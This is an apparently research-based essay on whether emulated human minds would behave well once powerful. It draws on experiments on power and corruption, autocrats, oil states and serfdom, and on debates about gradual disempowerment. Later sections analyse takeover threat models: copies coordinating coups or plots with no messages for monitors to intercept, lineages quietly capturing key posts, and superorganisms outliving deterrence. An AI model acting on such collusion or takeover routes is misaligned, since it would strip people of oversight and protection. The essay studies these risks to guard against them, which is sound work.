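The argument is plausible but rests mostly on an analogy, and Dai has called for empirical research into how large the problem is. The evidence from diplomats' parking and students' die rolls doesn't settle it, because parking and dice are familiar to everyone. In more recent comments, Dai is gloomier, writing that most people lack the ability and the philosophical tradition needed to reflect well on their values, and that morality is largely a competition for status. If so, some norms that appear internalised, like the wish to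 seem honest about a die roll, depend on an audience.

Dai does not conclude that emulations must be unsafe. In one of the 2018 posts, Dai proposes putting emulated people in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, with others for company, and designing an AI to serve the values they would eventually settle on. Shah replied in the Alignment Newsletter that he would often trust real people with something at stake more than sheltered ones who judge events from afar. Dai's emulated people would also stay trustworthy by living ordinary lives, which gives up much of what attracted participants in the Foresight workshops, who hoped for emulations powerful enough to compete with AI.

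## Do people behave worse when they gain power?

An emulation strong enough to compete with AI would hold far more power than the person it came from, and people with great power have often behaved badly. The Victorian historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely".

There are three common explanations of why powerful people behave badly, with different implications for an emulation of a decent person. If power changes people, the emulation would get worse as it gained power, however carefully someone had chosen whom to scan. If bad people seek power, the crimes of past rulers are poor evidence about decent people who never wanted to rule, and choosing the right person to scan could solve much of the problem. If power only frees people to do what they always wanted, the emulation would act on wishes that the original never had the chance to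 fulfill. It would be safe only if those wishes were good, which is hard to learn from the life of someone who had little power.

All three explanations could be partly true. Experiments can help separate them, because assigning power at random rules out the possibility that bad people sought it.

### Giving students power over others

*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes an early experiment of this kind, which the psychologist David Kipnis ran in 1972, and reports an attempt to repeat it. Kipnis had 28 business students each supervise workers in a simulated job. Half of the students could transfer workers and raise or cut their pay, while the others could only persuade them. The students with formal powers relied on persuasion in 16% of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also rated their workers lower and were less likely than the other students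 were to think the workers were motivated by the job itself. Only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the students without powers.

Managers who can set pay will naturally use it to motivate people, so the 16% figure doesn't show that anyone behaved badly. The contempt for the workers is more worrying, but each group had only 14 students, so the difference over coffee is roughly five students against eleven. In MacLellan's own version, a pilot study with 28 attempts at influence, students with formal powers used them in only one of their sixteen attempts, which is too little evidence to confirm or refute Kipnis.

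In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran a larger experiment with real money. They randomly assigned 162 Swiss business students to be leaders and let each one decide how much the leader and the followers would earn. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 points by making the follower lose 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that cost followers more than the leader gained.

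| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options (including the most selfish) | 59% | 78% |

A second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said which option a responsible leader should choose, and about 3% picked the selfish one. The leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages. Some kept one follower and three options throughout. Others got two more followers in the second stage and the most selfish option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

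This is the best experimental evidence that power makes ordinary people behave worse, but Bendahan and colleagues' definition of power included a larger temptation, a fourth option that paid leaders three times as much as the ordinary selfish one. In the second experiment, the estimated share of leaders who behaved selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20% to 25% when they got more followers, and then to 39% when the fourth option was added. More followers also meant less harm to each. When a leader took 50 extra points, a single follower lost 60 points, but three followers lost only 20 each. Some leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one.

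So the experiment can't show whether power changed the leaders or gave them a chance to do what they would always have done for that much money. The distinction may not matter much to people living alongside an emulation, because great power would bring larger temptations either way. For example, an emulation could take a very small amount from each of a billion people.

### Does good character protect people from power?

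Bendahan and colleagues had measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks earlier. Honest leaders behaved less selfishly at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it affected the others. Testosterone seemed to matter more, since power had a larger effect on leaders with high levels. Mead et al. (2018) likewise found that power made people with high testosterone feel more entitled and more willing to misuse their position, but didn't have this effect on people with low testosterone. An emulation would have no glands, so its makers would have to decide how much simulated testosterone to supply. They could in principle choose a low level, though nobody knows what else that would change.

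*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) examined moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, but people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a decision. If that is right, an emulation of such a person might behave better with power than without it.

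The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders control over other people's money, while DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of being powerful. Bendahan's experiment is closer to an emulation's situation. The feeling of power is also hard to study, because many experiments produce it just by asking people to recall a time when they had power over someone.

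That method has not worked reliably. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports two preregistered studies in which standard methods failed to make people feel more powerful or care less about their reputations. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect data, so that they can't adjust it to suit the results.) Lammers et al. suggest that the method works only when people find it easy to recall having power. That may be true, but the explanation came after the failures. Even making people feel more powerful may not change how they behave. Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of research, discusses a replication in which people who stood in confident poses felt more powerful but behaved no differently.

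Foulk and colleagues used the method in real workplaces. They followed 108 managers for ten working days and made them feel powerful on half of those days. The results largely fit Acton's view, but the managers had the same actual power every day.

### The rich are not reliably worse

In 2012 Paul Piff and four colleagues published seven studies that seemed to show that people of high social class behave worse. According to *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status*, the studies found that higher-class people were more likely to break traffic laws, take valued goods, lie in negotiations and cheat to win a prize. Wealth makes people less dependent on others, as emulation might, so these results, if true, would be some reason to worry about how emulated minds would behave.

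According to Discover, the psychologist Gregory Francis called the results of the seven studies "unbelievable" because all of them were statistically significant. Even if the effect was real and each study had a 60% chance of detecting it, the chance that all seven would do so is only about 3% (0.6^7), so some unsuccessful results may be missing.

Later studies support this suspicion. FORRT's record of replications, *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, lists two that failed and one with mixed results. One of the failures, *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* (2023), repeated both of the original field studies and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) tested 35 claims about social class on 33,536 people. About half replicated,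 but Piff's finding about lying in negotiations did not.

The best summary is *Social class and prosociality* (2025), which combined 471 studies of more than 2.3 million people. People of higher class were slightly more helpful and generous, with a correlation of 0.065. The correlation was also 0.065 when people acted in public, but only 0.016 when they acted in private, so the extra generosity of higher-class people seems to have depended partly on having an audience.

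Being rich is also different from ruling, because a rich person in a working state still faces courts, competitors and newspapers. These studies therefore can't show how someone who escapes all of them would behave.

### Who wants power?

Dishonest people may also be more likely to end up with power. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) asked 179 employees to roll a virtual die five times and told them that only those with a total of at least 14 would qualify for well-paid extra work. The die was programmed so that everyone's rolls totaled 12, but 35% claimed 14 or more. Managers and supervisors were more likely to cheat. They were also more dominant on average, meaning that they tended to be more forceful with others to get their way.

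Kim and Guinote conclude that the link between power and dishonesty may come from the kind of people who gain power. Their data only partly support this. When they took dominance into account, the link between power and cheating was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate fell by only about a sixth, so most of the link remained unexplained. When they assigned power at random in two further studies, its effects were inconsistent.

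A German study described in Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* also suggests that character matters. In it, 76 people imprisoned for high-level white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers who had not gone to prison. But the psychologist Dacher Keltner disputes the idea that bad people rise to power. He said on Hidden Brain's *The Perils of Power* that in schools, summer camps and workplaces, people gain power by paying attention to others and being generous. If he is right, powerful people often start out better than average, and their later misconduct would be evidence that power changed them.

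Who seeks power also depends on what the job offers. The economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had more than 600 students in Bangalore roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the total they reported. Students who reported suspiciously high totals were more likely to want a government job. Cheating at the game was also linked to real misconduct, since government nurses who seemed to cheat were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

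Sebastian Barfort and three colleagues found the reverse among students in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Students who cheated were more likely than honest ones to prefer the private sector to working for the state. They also cared more about money, and an honest official in Denmark earns less than a successful lawyer. Barfort and colleagues calculated that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants.

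People scanned early could gain wealth, a chance of escaping death and perhaps power over millions of copies. Many volunteers would probably want those things badly, so whoever chose among them would need to be more careful than an employer filling an ordinary job. Choosing a reluctant person might help, but if Keltner is right, even a generous person could behave worse after gaining power.

### An evolutionary guess

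Yudkowsky has proposed an evolutionary reason why sincere people might change when they gain power. He suggests that among human ancestors, a man who used power to take several wives and favour his children would have left more descendants. But nobody would have helped him gain power if he had announced that plan, and people are not perfect liars. Evolution might therefore have produced people who honestly believe that the current leaders are corrupt and that they themselves would rule for everyone's good. Once in charge, they would enjoy power more than they expected and think of good reasons to keep it, without ever having planned to betray their cause.

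Yudkowsky allows that others might call this hypothesis a just-so story. One problem, which he mentions, is that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to resist anyone who tries to dominate them, so few ancestors may have had much power to abuse. The hypothesis also fits Hitler and Stalin badly. They used their power to gain more of it and to destroy supposed enemies, and neither had many children or lived as luxuriously as he could have.

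If the hypothesis is right, a candidate for scanning could pass any test of sincerity and still be dangerous, because their brain would contain a reaction to power that had never been triggered. Yudkowsky thinks the temptation can be resisted, though. When he realised he could publish a one-sided account of a journalist who had treated him unfairly, he felt a rush of pleasure, which faded within minutes once he recognised what it was. He also praises George Washington for refusing a crown. He thinks someone who has resisted the temptation should look for ways to avoid taking power, rather than conclude that they are fit to hold it.

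### Mayors who cannot run again

Office-holders give better evidence about large stakes than students do. Brazil limits mayors to two consecutive terms, and since 2003 the federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. In 2011 the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports to compare mayors, and found that those who could run for re-election misappropriated 27% less than those who could not.

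Second-term mayors have more experience than first-term mayors and have already won twice. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and with mayors who had gained experience in earlier offices. The difference remained. It was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption, which suggests that the hope of re-election restrains mayors more in those places.

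These mayors had all sought power, and the second-term mayors had no more of it than the others. They behaved worse because they had lost a reason to please voters. But elections restrained mayors only moderately, since those who wanted re-election took just 27% less than the rest. Some mayors in both groups took nothing that the auditors could find.

An emulation that gained office and could not lose it would be like a mayor in a final term, except that it would never have to leave.

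### What happens when rulers die

Death limits even rulers whom nobody else can remove. In 2005, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used deaths in office to measure how much leaders affect economic growth. They studied deaths because a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, whereas a leader who loses an election during a recession may have caused the recession or merely been blamed for it. Jones and Olken examined 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, and found that growth often changed sharply afterwards. They estimated that a leader who was one standard deviation better would raise growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

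Jones and Olken found that the effect was strongest for autocrats, with no clear effect in democracies. In China, for instance, growth averaged about 1.7% a year under Mao and 6.4% after his death in 1976. But their test showed only that growth changed, for better or worse, since death removes good autocrats as well as bad ones. Still, because rulers die, no single ruler's mistakes can last for ever.

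Dictatorships usually survive the death of the dictator. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Assassination may do more to open up a political system. In another study, Jones and Olken compared successful assassinations with attempts that narrowly failed, and found that autocracies were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after the successful ones. If the ruler were an emulation with a backup, a successful assassination would be much more like a failed one, since the ruler could be running again within hours.

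The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied European monarchs between 1000 and 1799 and found that a monarch's natural death made civil war more likely, especially where no clear rule determined who came next. A ruler who never died would spare a country these wars, but would also deprive people of the hope that lets them endure a bad ruler and plan for something better.

Removing death would not by itself make anyone rule for ever, because many autocrats fall to coups and revolts. If a ruler has a constant yearly chance *d* of dying and a yearly chance *c* of being overthrown, and these chances are small, the average reign lasts roughly

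1 / (*c* + *d*) years.

If a ruler's yearly chance of being overthrown (*c*) is 5% and yearly chance of dying (*d*) is 3%, the average reign is 12.5 years. Removing death raises the average only to 20 years, though that is longer than most reigns. If copies of the ruler staffed the government and cut the yearly chance of overthrow to 0.5%, the average would rise to 200 years. The danger therefore comes mainly from a ruler who does not die and can also be copied.

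An uploaded dictator would also be unlikely to retire. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that a virtual palace and virtual servants would not be enough, because dictators also want security, admiration and the ability to make others live as they think best. He adds that dictators rarely step down because they have made so many enemies that they no longer feel safe without power. A well-hidden backup might ease that fear, but an emulation could also fear being deleted, or being captured by people who could restart it whenever they liked.

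### Would a ruler with a long future plunder less?

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to prefer rulers who expect to stay in power. In 1993 he compared a roving bandit, who robs a village and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who settles there and robs it every year. The roving bandit takes everything, but the stationary bandit does better by taking a fixed share, because people who can keep the rest will work and invest, leaving more to take the next year. He also gains by keeping other bandits out and building roads. Olson thought that governments might have begun this way, and that subjects who wished their king a long life could be sincere.

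The argument depends on how much the ruler values the future. Suppose that he can collect a tax of 30 every year, or seize all the wealth in the country once for 300, after which there is nothing left to tax. Let his discount factor be *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. If he collects the first tax now, the whole stream of taxes is worth

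30 / (1 − *δ*).

At a discount factor of 0.95 that is 600, so he taxes. At 0.8 it is 150, so he plunders. The two choices are worth the same at 0.9. A ruler who might soon die or fall from power should give the future less weight, which makes plunder more attractive. An emulation that had backups and felt secure would have more reason to tax, even if it didn't care about an heir.

Some evidence supports Olson's view. In 1996 he and three colleagues reported that property and contracts were more secure under autocrats who had been in power longer. But protecting property may also help autocrats stay in power, and there are exceptions, such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for almost 32 years and plundered it throughout.

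The Brazilian mayors seem to support Olson as well, since those who might stay in office stole less. But they could stay only if voters re-elected them, which gave them a reason to behave well. An emulation that nobody could remove would stay in power however it behaved, and Olson's argument gives it a reason only to avoid destroying its own income. It could still silence critics, take whatever share of output suited it best and kill people who threatened its rule. Even this limited restraint assumes that the ruler lives off its subjects' work, and an emulation that used its own copies as staff might not need taxpayers.

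Running fast could also make an immortal ruler impatient. Taxes from a human economy arrive in calendar time, but an emulation might discount future income by subjective time. Suppose it values income one subjective year away at 99% of the same income now, and runs 100 times faster than a human brain. Each calendar year then lasts a subjective century, so it values next year's taxes at 0.99^100, or about 37%, of this year's. The taxes in the example would be worth only about 47 to it, less than the 300 it could seize at once. The ruler could avoid this by slowing down or pausing between tax payments, but it might not dare to if it had rivals.

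### How copying could turn a small advantage into power

Human rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A general who wants to seize a capital has to persuade officers to join him, and any of them might refuse or inform on him. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers and each is 90% likely to join. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 join is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance rises to 90% if they are copies of one person and all decide alike.

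Copying also makes a coup more likely when the officers are loyal. If each of 20 independent officers is only 10% likely to join, the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If the 20 are copies who all make the same decision, the chance is 10%. A government that staffed its army with copies of one very trustworthy mind could therefore face a greater risk of a united revolt than one with a mixed and less trustworthy army. Real copies might not all agree, but they would start with the same grievances and could be won over by the same offers.

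A lineage could reach that position without anyone planning it. In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn so much more than others who are almost as good. Once recordings exist, the best singer can serve the whole market, so most listeners have little reason to buy the second best. A human surgeon can perform only a few operations a day, but copies of an emulated surgeon could serve the whole market, as could copies of a drone pilot, systems administrator or adviser to ministers. If one lineage were 5% better at a job for the same price, every employer might independently choose it. The lineage could then hold most of the important posts in a country without anyone having voted for that or even noticed it.

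High running costs would slow this down. Running 1,000 of the first emulations would cost at least $20 million an hour, and whoever supplied the chips would know about them. At that stage, the human owner would be more likely to gain power than the emulations. Dictators have often fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds. An owner who could copy one obedient soldier and delete the copies that hesitated would have less to fear from a refusal. The emulation's decency would then protect people only if it survived this selection for obedience.

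Dearnaley proposes limiting political power by having all copies of one person share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves. A million copies could still campaign, lobby, run the ministries or command the weapons. One of his readers thought that someone could switch off troublemakers or copy them less often. That would work only as long as whoever had that power was willing to use it and the troublemakers didn't control the machines.

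## Would emulations respect people they no longer need?

A ruler without a conscience may still treat people decently if he needs them to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army. Olson's stationary bandit spared his villagers because he lived off their work. Need restrains ordinary people too, since an employer who abuses good workers may lose them. The first emulations would need humans to supply their chips and electricity. Later ones might get workers, soldiers and companionship from their own copies, and could then neglect or rob people without losing anything they needed.

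The danger depends on how much of the decent treatment that people have received in the past came from being needed.

### Whose support a ruler needs

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed selectorate theory to explain why some governments serve the public better than others. Their paper *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power, which might be millions of voters or a handful of generals.

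Suppose a leader can spend $100 million either on cash for supporters or on better roads worth $500 to each resident. If the leader needs only 1,000 supporters, the cash comes to $100,000 each, so the leader pays them and doesn't improve the roads. With a million supporters, the cash comes to $100 each, and roads are the better way to please them. The leader switches to roads once more than 200,000 supporters are needed.

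Small coalitions also tend to be loyal, because a member who defects is unlikely to get a place in the next one. If a challenger picks *W* people at random from a selectorate of *S*, the defector's chance is *W*/*S*, which is 50% if the coalition is half of the selectorate but only 0.1% if it is 1,000 people out of a million.

King Leopold II is the theory's most striking example, because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium he needed an elected parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave more men the vote. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he needed only a small armed force. To make villagers collect rubber, it took hostages and killed people who resisted. Leopold had the same character in both countries, but racism and distance surely contributed to the difference in how he ruled them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect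 of the coalition. Still, his conduct in Belgium would have been a terrible guide to how he treated people in the Congo.

In 2008 the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticised the statistics behind some tests of selectorate theory. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues accepted a criticism of how they had handled control variables, but maintained that the size of the winning coalition still predicts what governments provide. If an emulation's copies ran the army and the ministries, its winning coalition might include nobody else.

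### Governments that live on oil

Oil revenue resembles the output of emulated workers because a government can collect either with little work from its citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that such comparisons can't show causation, because an oil-rich autocracy may have been an autocracy for centuries before it produced oil. They instead compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil held democracy back.

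Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and found some support for both sides. Oil may have done democracy no harm before the 1970s, but there has been a pronounced "resource curse" since about 1980. They attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. The political scientist Ranjit Lall later used a different method for handling gaps in the data and also found a negative relationship between oil and democracy only after the nationalisations. The timing fits the idea that rulers become less accountable when they gain money of their own, since countries had plenty of oil before then.

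If so, governments should become more democratic when their oil production declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries after their production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. A war or a revolution could both cut oil production and change the government, so the decline in oil may not have caused all of this increase.

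Independent income also seems to affect how rulers respond to unrest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that a leader who fears a revolt can either appease people or suppress the freedoms they need to organise, such as freedom of assembly. Suppression reduces the income of leaders who depend on their citizens' work, because people who can't meet or share information are less productive. Leaders with oil or foreign aid lose less income this way.

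These effects are real but moderate, and some people do well under governments that don't need their work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review, counts citizens of the Gulf States among the groups who may show how people fare without jobs. In 2001 most of those states employed over 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs are partly a way of sharing out oil money. But Gulf rulers still want their citizens' acquiescence, and they belong to the same families and faith. Humans might have less to offer a lineage of emulations.

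### Being needed can make things worse

Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Migrants do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf States, yet many have lived under rules that let an employer decide whether they could change jobs or leave the country. Leopold mistreated the Congolese even though he needed them to collect rubber.

Economists have argued about how serfdom was affected by the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third of Europe's people and made labour scarce. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of serfdom in the Baltics, summarises the dispute. In 1970 Evsey Domar proposed that scarce labour encourages serfdom, because landlords would rather tie workers down than bid for them. That seems to fit eastern Europe, where serfdom intensified, but Robert Brenner pointed out that serfdom declined in western Europe, which lost a similar share of its people.

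Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, offer a model that allows for both outcomes. A worker who refuses an employer's terms gets

*u* − *g*,

where *u* is the value of the best alternative and *g* is the harm that the employer can inflict on someone who refuses. If a peasant could earn 10 in town and the landlord's men can inflict harm worth 6, the landlord has to offer only 4. Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable. It also raises wages in the towns, which makes workers harder to hold. Coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think grain prices probably mattered more in the east, where peasants had fewer alternatives.

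| Group | Did those in charge need their labour? | Could they leave or vote? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congolese under Leopold | Yes | No | Forced labour and mass death |
| Eastern European peasants after the Black Death | Yes | Few could | Serfdom intensified |
| Western European peasants after the Black Death | Yes | Many could move | Serfdom declined |
| Gulf citizens | Very little | They could leave, but had little say in government | A comfortable living from the state |

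So being needed protects people mainly when they can withhold what others need from them. By this reasoning, the emulations themselves would be in the most danger at first, because their labour would be very valuable and they couldn't leave the machines they run on. The model also implies that selling coerced workers to new employers makes the workers worse off, because the buyers are more productive and so coerce them harder.

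Humans would face the opposite danger later. Emulations with millions of copies would have no reason to enslave people for their labor, but they might still want the land, electricity and metal that people use.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. People influence the economy, culture and the state explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people's implicit influence fades, and their explicit influence may soon fade too, even if no AI seizes power. A government that gets its money and security from machines would, like an oil state, have less reason to listen to its citizens.

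A general strike can bring the government down if people produce 90% of a country's output. If emulations produce 99% of it, a strike by every human would cut output by at most 1%.

The earlier essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also warns that AI that can replace human labour would give society less incentive to care about people and would entrench those already in power.

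Tom Davidson replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people would lose their wages but points out that some would still own capital. If AIs are property and earn nothing, all income goes to their human owners. Even if AIs did earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. Davidson thinks the likelier dangers are that a few people end up with nearly all the power, or that the AIs are badly misaligned.

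This reply is weaker for emulations than for ordinary AI. If emulations had the legal rights of the people they came from, they could own property, including the machines they run on. If people owned them instead, the owners could live off their work, but the emulations would have the same reasons to resent this that a human would have.

Owning capital may not be enough to keep people secure either. Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humans with the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but lost its leading position to industrialists. Many British aristocrats stayed rich for generations, but the law still protected their estates. People who live on investments depend more on such protection than workers do, because someone who can still earn wages will probably survive losing their savings,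 while someone who cannot may starve.

Jan Kulveit added in a discussion of Davidson's essay that owners can keep their formal title but lose control of what they own. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has no say in how the money is spent. Another participant objected that English kings did not give up their powers peacefully. Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another, and the rest learned from this to give way.

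Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, similarly argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and describe a society that slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects that people would organise, that countries would adopt AI at different speeds, and that fear of what was coming might cause a crisis before the technology did. People probably would resist, but resistance is most effective while others still need the people who resist, so they would have to act early, when the harm was still hard to see. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* instead questions whether today's institutions serve people as well as the theory assumes when it describes what AI would erode.

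The economist Tyler Cowen makes a simpler objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment* (2025). He notes that any one person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite to plunder a law-abiding individual, because so many people would have to collude. Cowen sees no good reason to expect AIs in America and China to collude against humans, any more than the rich collude across borders today.

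### A law that the strong also need

Robin Hanson had explained years earlier on his blog, Overcoming Bias, why collusion might be so rare. He compared living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and cares less about what the locals value than about whether they respect property. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their savings for a long time if the machines use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

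Small savings could grow into large sums in a booming economy. If investments double ten times, $1,000 becomes $1,024,000. But this helps only people who have something to invest and whose claims the courts still enforce.

Hanson points out that working people could exterminate retirees today and stop paying for them. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he gives three reasons why they don't:

- Organising it would be costly, so the victims would need to own enough to make it worthwhile.
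- Once people had done it to one group, they could more easily do it to another, and everyone would fear being next.
- Retirees have friends, relatives and business partners throughout society, who would warn them, object and fight back.

Comparing biological humans to retirees makes the argument that emulations would respect them look stronger than it is, because most workers love someone who is retired and expect to retire themselves. In many countries retirees also vote in large numbers. An emulation might remember being a biological human but wouldn't expect to become one again.

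Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, at first doubted that law could protect people from much more powerful machines. She then worked through why it might. Her starting point is a single AI dealing with a single person. If the person's property is worth *V*, taking it costs *C* and the person would produce *H* if left alone, the AI gains by taking it when

*V* − *C* > *H*.

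One argument is that a capable AI might soon be better off robbing someone, because it could use their property far better than they could. Grace objects that this reasoning doesn't carry over to a world with many AIs and many people.

Without law, whichever coalition is strongest takes what it wants. Coalitions shift, so those who rob others may later be robbed, and everyone suffers from the constant conflict. Law is a way to avoid this because the members of a very large group in effect commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked. An attacker faces the combined strength of the group, so the victim's own weakness hardly matters.

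The arrangement fails if most of the group, weighted by power, decides to rob a minority. Grace thinks this is hard to organise. The plotters have to recruit a majority without alerting anyone who would punish them. The people they approach risk punishment merely for keeping quiet, and a larger plot is both easier to notice and more alarming. If each of *n* recruits independently has a probability *q* of informing, the plot stays secret with probability

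(1 − *q*)^*n*.

Even if only one recruit in 1,000 would inform on the others, a plot with 1,000 members has a 37% chance of staying secret, and a plot with 10,000 has almost no chance.

A successful plot would also frighten the people who carried it out. They would then belong to a smaller group that had just shown it would rob its weakest members. Suppose that the victims own a share *s* of all wealth, and the robbers divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each robber's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). If there is a probability *p* that a robber becomes a later victim and loses everything, joining in pays on average only when

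(1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*) > 1,

which simplifies to *p* < *s*. If humans owned 5% of the world's wealth, a 5% risk of being next would be enough to make robbing them a bad bet. By this measure, people would become less worth robbing as their share of wealth shrank.

Both safeguards depend on nobody being sure whom the others will side with. Grace therefore worries most about an obvious dividing line in society. If everyone can see two camps, then even without secret meetings, each member of the stronger camp can expect the rest to join an attack. The line also gives the attackers a natural place to stop, since there may be no other division as clear. They therefore need not fear being next, and *p* falls towards zero.

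The evidence for these safeguards is mixed. People may refrain from robbing the elderly out of kindness, which would make their restraint weaker evidence that the law works. Grace suggests looking instead at people whom others would not mind robbing, such as criminals, some foreigners and hated minorities. She thinks the law usually protects even them to some extent, but says she had not looked into it extensively. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that genocide has been common over the past 200 years. Hanson wrote in a 1994 essay on uploads that violence is more frequent between groups that live apart, so the history of genocide may be a better argument for avoiding divisions between groups than for relying on the law.

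Emulations would start with human sympathy and human friends, an advantage over the robots that Grace had in mind. But the line between people with bodies and people without them is very clear. Family ties would blur it if billions of people had an emulated parent or spouse, but hardly anyone would have one if employers wanted copies of only the thousand best workers.

### How copies make collusion easier

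Copies that decided alike would weaken the first safeguard, just as they would make a coup easier. If 10,000 plotters came from ten lineages of such copies, the plot would depend on ten decisions. With the same one-in-1,000 risk of informing for each decision, the plot's chance of staying secret would rise from almost nothing to 99%. Copies might not need to discuss the plot, because each could guess what the others would do by asking what it would do itself, and there would then be no messages to intercept. The same likeness would protect people if the lineages were honest, because the plotters could not win over one copy at a time.

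A lineage that controlled a large share of the world's computers would also have less to fear from the precedent, because it would be too strong to become the next victim.

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour lineages whose members are willing to die for the group. He calls such a lineage a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony.

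A superorganism's main advantage would be cheap labour. An owner could save an emulation in its freshest, most alert state, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. A person who works eight hours a day at 60% of their best rate does 4.8 hours' worth of peak work, while a chain of fresh copies could do 24, five times as much, on the same hardware. Members of a superorganism would accept being deleted, which most people would not. The group could also try out teaching methods or brain alterations on thousands of copies and keep only the copies that improved most.

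Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms. Owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of running a copy. At that point even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned them might fall behind one that did not. He finds it plausible that some people would accept life in a superorganism. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Others might die willingly for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if another copy would carry on their projects.

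Superorganisms could be dangerous in war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy completely but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Such losses would horrify people who care about their own survival. A superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies once it had rebuilt the hardware, so a threat that deters a human country might not deter it.

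Emulations might also keep the peace with one another in a way that left humans out. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side. Everyone would know the inspectors' loyalties, and regular resets to a saved state would stop them from changing sides or carrying secrets home. Hanson's argument assumes that the strong need a law they share with the weak, but superorganisms with such inspectors might not need one. Biological humans could not serve on the teams because nobody can copy or reset them, though emulations chosen by humans perhaps could.

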